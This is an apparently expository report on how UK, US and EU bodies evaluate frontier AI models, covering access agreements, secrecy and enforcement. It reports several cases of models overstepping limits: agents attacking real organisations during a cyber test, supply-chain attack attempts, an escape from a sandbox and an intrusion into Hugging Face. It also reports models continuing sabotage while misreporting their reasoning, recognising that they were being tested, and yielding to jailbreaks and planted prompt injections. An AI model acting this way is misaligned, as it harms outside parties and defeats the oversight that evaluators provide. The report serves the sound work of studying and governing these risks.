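Human testers are slow, so a team that fails to break a safeguard in two weeks may have run out of time. In February 2026 the institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes it easier to test new versions of a safeguard, and it may break safeguards that a human team could not.

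Users can remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights. One proposed protection is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute tried this on open protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) might undo it.

### Abilities and tendencies

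For loss of control, the institute runs separate tests for what a system can do and what it tends to do. RepliBench, a set of tasks it published in 2025, measures the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines. SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, tests whether an AI agent can break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which its operators run it.

In an ability test, evaluators tell the model to do something dangerous, such as escape its sandbox. A model that escapes was following instructions, so evaluators need a tendency test to learn whether it would have tried on its own.

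A model that tends to break rules but has little skill will probably get caught, and a highly skilled model may be safe if it reliably follows instructions. As models improve, fewer will be too weak to escape, so the case for their safety will depend on evidence about how they tend to behave, which is harder to get than evidence about what they can do.

Some of the institute's evidence came by accident. In July 2026 it was testing several models on a hacking challenge and had deliberately given them internet access, as an attacker would have. The institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were among those ten, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*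 (2026).

The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after it had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs evaluations (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An outside evaluator that holds dangerous models can itself cause harm, so developers have fair reason to ask about its security before they share models with it.

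### The GPT-6 Astra test

The institute also based a loss-of-control test on the incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute examined whether the model would do what Mythos 5 had done, using a simulation where it could not hurt anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software the target depends on. In this test, that meant tampering with open-source code that belonged to people outside the exercise.

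The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios. Each gave GPT-6 Astra a difficult hacking challenge, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack, and internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios opened with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, so that the researchers could study a model late in a long task without running the whole task. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that GPT-6 Astra dealt with. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and they could read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning.

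AI graders marked the runs, and researchers checked their work. The most severe outcome was an attempt to put malicious code into an outsider's project. GPT-6 Astra attempted this in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though the team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still at an earlier stage of an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

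The instructions were arguably unclear, because the list of permitted targets omitted the public internet but did not explicitly forbid attacking it. The researchers therefore took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most bad behaviour in early testing and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (8%). Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but in those four runs the model still attacked a target it had been told to leave alone.

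In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. An operator would want a model to ask, but asking gives no protection if the model accepts a meaningless answer.

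The scenario writer was told which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, and the researchers picked ten of the hundred scenarios because GPT-6 Astra did badly in them, so the 29% doesn't estimate how often it would attack someone in ordinary use. Leaving out those ten scenarios lowers the rate only to about 26%, if the headline figure covers 500 runs. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they looked for one kind of misconduct in a limited set of situations, and that OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of it.

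The researchers' main worry is that GPT-6 Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. It sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation and cited them as reasons an attack would be harmless. This may explain part of the rise from the older models, which made such remarks less often. But the model was inconsistent, calling the same target real at one point and simulated at another. It once called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. The researchers suspect that such claims were sometimes an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

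A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), supports that suspicion. The researchers recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its victims were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since an agent that attacks whenever it convinces itself that nobody is real will eventually attack real people.

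### Why good behaviour proves less

A test in which the model behaves well is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the institute published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a study of Anthropic's models that included pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The institute set the models to work as research agents inside imaginary AI companies, in 297 scenarios, and reported that none attempted sabotage unprompted.

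The institute then ran a harsher version of the test. It gave each model a record of earlier work in which an agent had already begun to sabotage a project, and checked whether the model would correct the damage or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning conflicted with what it told users, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The situation is artificial, and the institute does not know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. But this version showed differences between models that had all looked the same in the gentler test.

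The clean result from the gentler test has another weakness, because all the models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from records of real use when the researchers asked. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not suspect a test unprompted, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both. Evaluators can look for unprompted suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but in December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, according to its pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

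A passed test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and a model without the tendency always passes the test. If a dangerous model would fail nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. But if it usually recognises the test, and fails only two times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. Repeating the test does not help if the model recognises it every time.

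A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it would anywhere else, but the evaluator cannot tell from a good result alone whether it has. OpenAI accepts part of this point about its own tests. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, the company states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

To make its tests more realistic, the AI Security Institute has built a tool that imitates the environments in which companies use models. But realism is hard to achieve. In a separate experiment, the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

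### Legal standing and funding

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is a research organisation, not a regulator, and Britain has no dedicated AI law under which it could demand to see a model or stop a release. It gets its money through the department, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. The institute advertises "substantial funding and computing resources" and "priority access to top models" to job applicants, but gives no figures.

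The institute needs computing resources to run its tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that fast-rising computing costs and the pace of AI development were making it hard for outside evaluators to keep up. A single run on Zero Energy may cost only $50, but hundreds of runs across many models and tests add up, and longer tasks need longer runs. One of the institute's responses is optstop, a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

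### Access by agreement

By early 2024, the institute had started testing models before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it describes its work on model security with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand harm from AI. Its list of updates includes no comparable agreement with Meta, xAI or Mistral AI.

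These arrangements do not cover the same set of companies as the Paris Call. Google works with the institute but has not signed the Call, while Mistral AI has signed it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the "existing practices and arrangements" that limit their promise in the Call already include a good deal of access. The GPT-6 Astra researchers used a version of the model before its public release, with the cyber filters off and its full reasoning visible. They did not need the weights because they used an endpoint, a connection to a model that runs elsewhere. The institute has also tested the internal monitoring that frontier companies use on their own systems, which no outsider could do with the public product.

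The institute's testing depends on the companies' consent. A developer could give it later access to its next model, or a more restricted version, and the institute would have no legal means to object. It might therefore hesitate to publish findings that embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test. It is somewhat reassuring that in 2026 the institute reported serious misconduct by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders cannot check whether it has withheld anything worse.

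The institute does not need a developer's consent to test a model with public weights, so it can choose its own tests and timing. However, its warnings come after anyone can download the model. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. In separate work, the institute estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

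### What the public can read

For its first two years, the institute mainly shared results inside government and with AI companies. It began sharing them more widely in December 2025 with the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents as a clear picture of what frontier systems can and cannot do. The institute now regularly publishes results for named models, often with a technical paper, and releases much of its testing software for free, including Inspect, the framework it runs evaluations on. It has also published an account of its own security incident.

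Developers can learn of the findings before the public does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, contained results from an early version of the supply-chain test. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic, because GPT-6 Astra had recognised the early version as artificial. The AI Security Institute published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on 28 September. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's account of the less realistic version.

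The institute and Anthropic also coordinated their publications on the July incident. Each released its own analysis of Mythos 5 on 23 October, so Anthropic evidently knew in advance that a report was coming. A preview lets a company correct errors, fix a weakness before criminals read about it, and prepare its own account. The published cases do not show whether a developer can ask for changes or how long it can delay a report. Readers would need to know both to judge how independent the final text is.

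## Government access to models before release in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not. American officials test these companies' models before release and publish very little of what they find. In 2026 they also influenced who could use the models and whether Britain's AI Security Institute could examine them first.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

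The main civilian evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so its agreements cover two companies that did not join the Paris Call.

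According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the May agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The stated subject is national security, which covers cyberattacks and weapons, and the announcement does not mention loss of control.

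CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The first was fired within days of being hired in April, and the second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

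Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, and CAISI has no protection from a government that wants American AI companies to succeed.

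### What CAISI has published

CAISI's most complete public results are on Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them.

One part of the evaluation tested hijacking. Testers gave an AI agent an ordinary task and planted hostile instructions in the material it handled, such as an instruction to send out the user's password. They then counted how often the agent obeyed. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on the American frontier models. This ratio should be read alongside the underlying rates, because 12% versus 1% and 60% versus 5% would both be twelvefold differences but have very different consequences for a customer.

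Another part tested safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, but matters less for a determined criminal, who can remove the safeguards anyway. The administration's AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study Chinese models, so the government chose the subject, and the results suited its policy of promoting American AI. That is a reason to want equally detailed results for American models, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

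The results of these evaluations are much harder to find. The May announcement gives the number of evaluations but no results from any of them. The companies publish some information, but they decide what to include. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their work with CAISI and the British institute to strengthen safeguards, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing.

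In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency, rather than CAISI, in charge of a new testing system. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role, through the Commerce Department.

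The system has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the government.

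The 30-day period therefore comes before the model's release to these partners, who may include operators of critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait longer. For example, a developer that gives the government a model on 1 September could share it with selected companies on 1 October and launch it publicly in November. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

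Trump called the framework voluntary, and the order states that its section on the framework may not be used to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the United States ahead in AI.

The framework is much narrower than the Paris Call. Only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered, so a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service identifies other possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing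 funds.

### Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's delay

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to keep every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had just released the model, which is the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The department cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

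The department relied on export controls, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because the company had little chance of checking every user's nationality in an hour and a half. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

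The legal basis was doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit, partly because officials had said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it. A model's future answers do not yet exist when a user gains access. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

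On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

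### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He makes his argument more fully in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the government removed one company's models from the market and then asked a competitor, which had seen what might happen if it refused, to limit its launch.

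People on the right make a similar case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cites the same two episodes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

The administration can answer that OpenAI agreed to its request and that the order rules out licensing. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. However, a court can rule only if someone sues, and a company may prefer a two-week delay to a long court fight with the government.

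Conner is right about the pressure, although two episodes do not prove that every new model needs approval. The word "licensing" may also make the system sound more orderly than it is, because applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. In June neither company had a published standard to meet, and the government acted against Fable because of reports about its safeguards, without citing a failed test under an agreed method. Axios' *AI+ Government* that month described the approach as a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

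The administration has since moved a little further from its opposition to regulation. In early October it set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Days later the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

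### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced this gave no immediate details of the measures the government would use or how it would report results. According to a report reproduced by the AI Now Institute, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released them.

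The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

| Testing | Who evaluates | Access | What the public can read |
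|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's company agreements | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | The number of evaluations, and whatever companies report |
| The June order's framework | Several agencies; the NSA decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order, but not the framework |
| CAISI's tests of Chinese models | CAISI | Public weights | Detailed results, at least until mid-2026 |

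### What other evaluators can learn

A private evaluator can study CAISI's published tests and repeat them on models with public weights. But it cannot find out from the government whether the NSA considers an unreleased American model covered, which tests officials ran on it, or what they found, so it cannot tell whether it is repeating the government's work or missing a danger that officials also missed. The order gives private evaluators no role of their own, although the developer and the government could choose one as a trusted partner.

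Foreign institutes may learn more through private channels. Granados Hernández, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a strong partnership between the British institute and the American government, built on the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. The two governments may exchange findings that neither publishes. Most other countries have no such partnership, and events in September showed that even Britain's access was insecure.

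That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. An official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

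The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A request to wait can still do almost as much damage as a ban. If a company plans to launch in five weeks and American testers take 30 days, the British institute has only a few days to find problems before release. The June export-control order went further, because its terms would have covered British evaluators as foreign nationals.

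This weakens the Paris Call directly. If the US government again asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back a model, the companies could comply, count the request among their "existing practices and arrangements", and still say they had kept their promise to support outside evaluators.

### Secrecy and public trust

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, by accident or on purpose, and the scores would stop measuring real skill. If the threshold for review were public, a developer would know exactly how far to hold down a model's score to avoid it. Detailed results could also help a hostile government learn which American systems a model can break into. Companies may also share more when they know their trade secrets will stay private.

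None of these reasons applies to the rules of the process. Officials could say who may delay a release, how long a review can last and how a company can object without revealing any test questions. They could also name the models they have tested once those models are on sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Secret rules require that kind of faith, because outsiders can't check whether officials treat Anthropic, which they are fighting in court, the same way as its competitors.

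Publishing test results requires more care, but Britain has shown that a government can publish some of them. The AI Security Institute reported how often named OpenAI models broke into its Zero Energy network. CAISI published similar comparisons for DeepSeek, so American officials already accept that publishing test scores need not endanger national security. They could also publish scores for American models once those models are released, and keep the methods classified.

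Secret testing can still make people safer if officials find a weakness and the developer fixes it before launch. But it gives customers little reason to trust the next model. When the administration cleared GPT-5.6 in July, the public could not know whether the model had passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or been cleared only because enough time had gone by.

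## Evaluation duties under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU to test them for serious risks, whereas in Britain and the United States officials test frontier models mainly because the companies agree to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine companies that fail to do the tests the Act requires. But the Act lets companies do this testing themselves. The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from a code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

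### Which models the duties cover

The duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

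Companies can calculate this figure before training begins, so it is a practical trigger, but it is a crude measure of danger. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

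The Act, as amended, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have legal duties in Europe even though the United States did not join the Paris Call.

Article 55 sets out the main duties. Companies must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The evaluations must include adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*).

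These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The extension matters little for frontier models, because companies have since replaced the ones they were selling in mid-2025.

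An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* shows. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the law gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

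### The code of practice

The code, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. A partial copy of the Commission's list of signatories on the website AI for Less Suffering includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic has also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

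Google and xAI have therefore accepted detailed terms for outside evaluation in Europe, although neither signed the Paris Call.

The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN, where a model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes them more harmful.
- Loss of control, which the chapter describes as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
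- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. For each of the four specified risks, a company sets measurable levels of danger, at least one of which its model has not yet reached. It then decides which levels are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced that risk.

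As in the Seoul commitments, the company chooses its own limits, but it must now explain them to an authority that can challenge them.

### When outsiders must test a model

For each systemic risk they have identified, signatories to the code "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" before release, in addition to the signatories' own evaluations. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing, proper information security, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets they will see.

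They must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, and be free to reach their own conclusions. It is unclear how this applies to a private firm that charges for its work. The code gives no cut-off for financial dependence, though a firm that earns 60% of its income from OpenAI could not afford to lose the contract as one that earns 2% could. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a July workshop on independence and qualifications, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) describes as a step towards firmer requirements.

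Under one of two exceptions, a company needs no outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has gone through the full process or was on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also be unaware of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

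This is a reasonable way to exempt a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It works less well for loss of control, because two models can have equal capabilities but different tendencies, and the code requires only "light-weight" benchmarks of capability. A company that has not checked carefully for a change in tendencies could honestly report that it knows of none.

The other exception applies when a company has searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company can then go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It must also explain the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which could ask whether poor pay or harsh contract terms had put evaluators off.

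### What access evaluators get

Outside evaluators are to receive the same kinds of support as the company's own testers. Depending on the test, they may get:

- the model's written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- its activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs)
- its logits (the raw scores from which it picks each word)
- relevant training data and past test results
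- enough computing power for long or repeated runs.

The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. That is far longer than the ten-day confidential review that met a company's Paris Call promise in the earlier example. The code also bars companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and the model's answers without permission, which keeps them from training the next model on the tests.

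After release, signatories must still give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing these evaluators, and they may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules on security and disclosure. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too.

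### Reports and publication

The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. Before launching a model, a signatory writes a Model Report with its test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

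The company must normally deliver the full report by the day it releases the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not approve models before launch, so it might not read the full evidence until three weeks after customers have started using a model. National security laws can also require a company to remove material from the report, so the AI Office might never receive the results of classified American tests, for example.

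The company must publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the company may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. This is close to the Paris Call's promise of "non-sensitive" findings, and in both cases the company is the first to decide what to withhold.

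Evaluators who test a model after release are in a stronger position. Under the European Commission's text, a company's disclosure policy must state that the company cannot delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger.

The code also sets numerical deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company must send a first report soon after it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in a serious incident.

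| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

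### The Commission's power to test models itself

The AI Office can also run its own evaluation. *Article 92* of the Act allows this either to check whether a company complies when its answers to questions are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

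Detailed rules from July 2026 give the European Commission one of the strongest powers of access that any evaluator has. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests.

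When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company being evaluated can object to a choice but cannot veto it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if initial evidence points to a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million.

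### How far the Commission has gone

As of early December 2026, the European Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with companies as "a first tool of choice". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this first use of the enforcement powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

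That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

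The AI Office then sent both companies questions about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said its requests covered "external evaluation" as well as security, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

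*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, so a company might argue that the Act does not cover a model still in internal testing. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission has the better argument if a later version goes on sale in Europe, but its case would be weaker if the company never sells the model.

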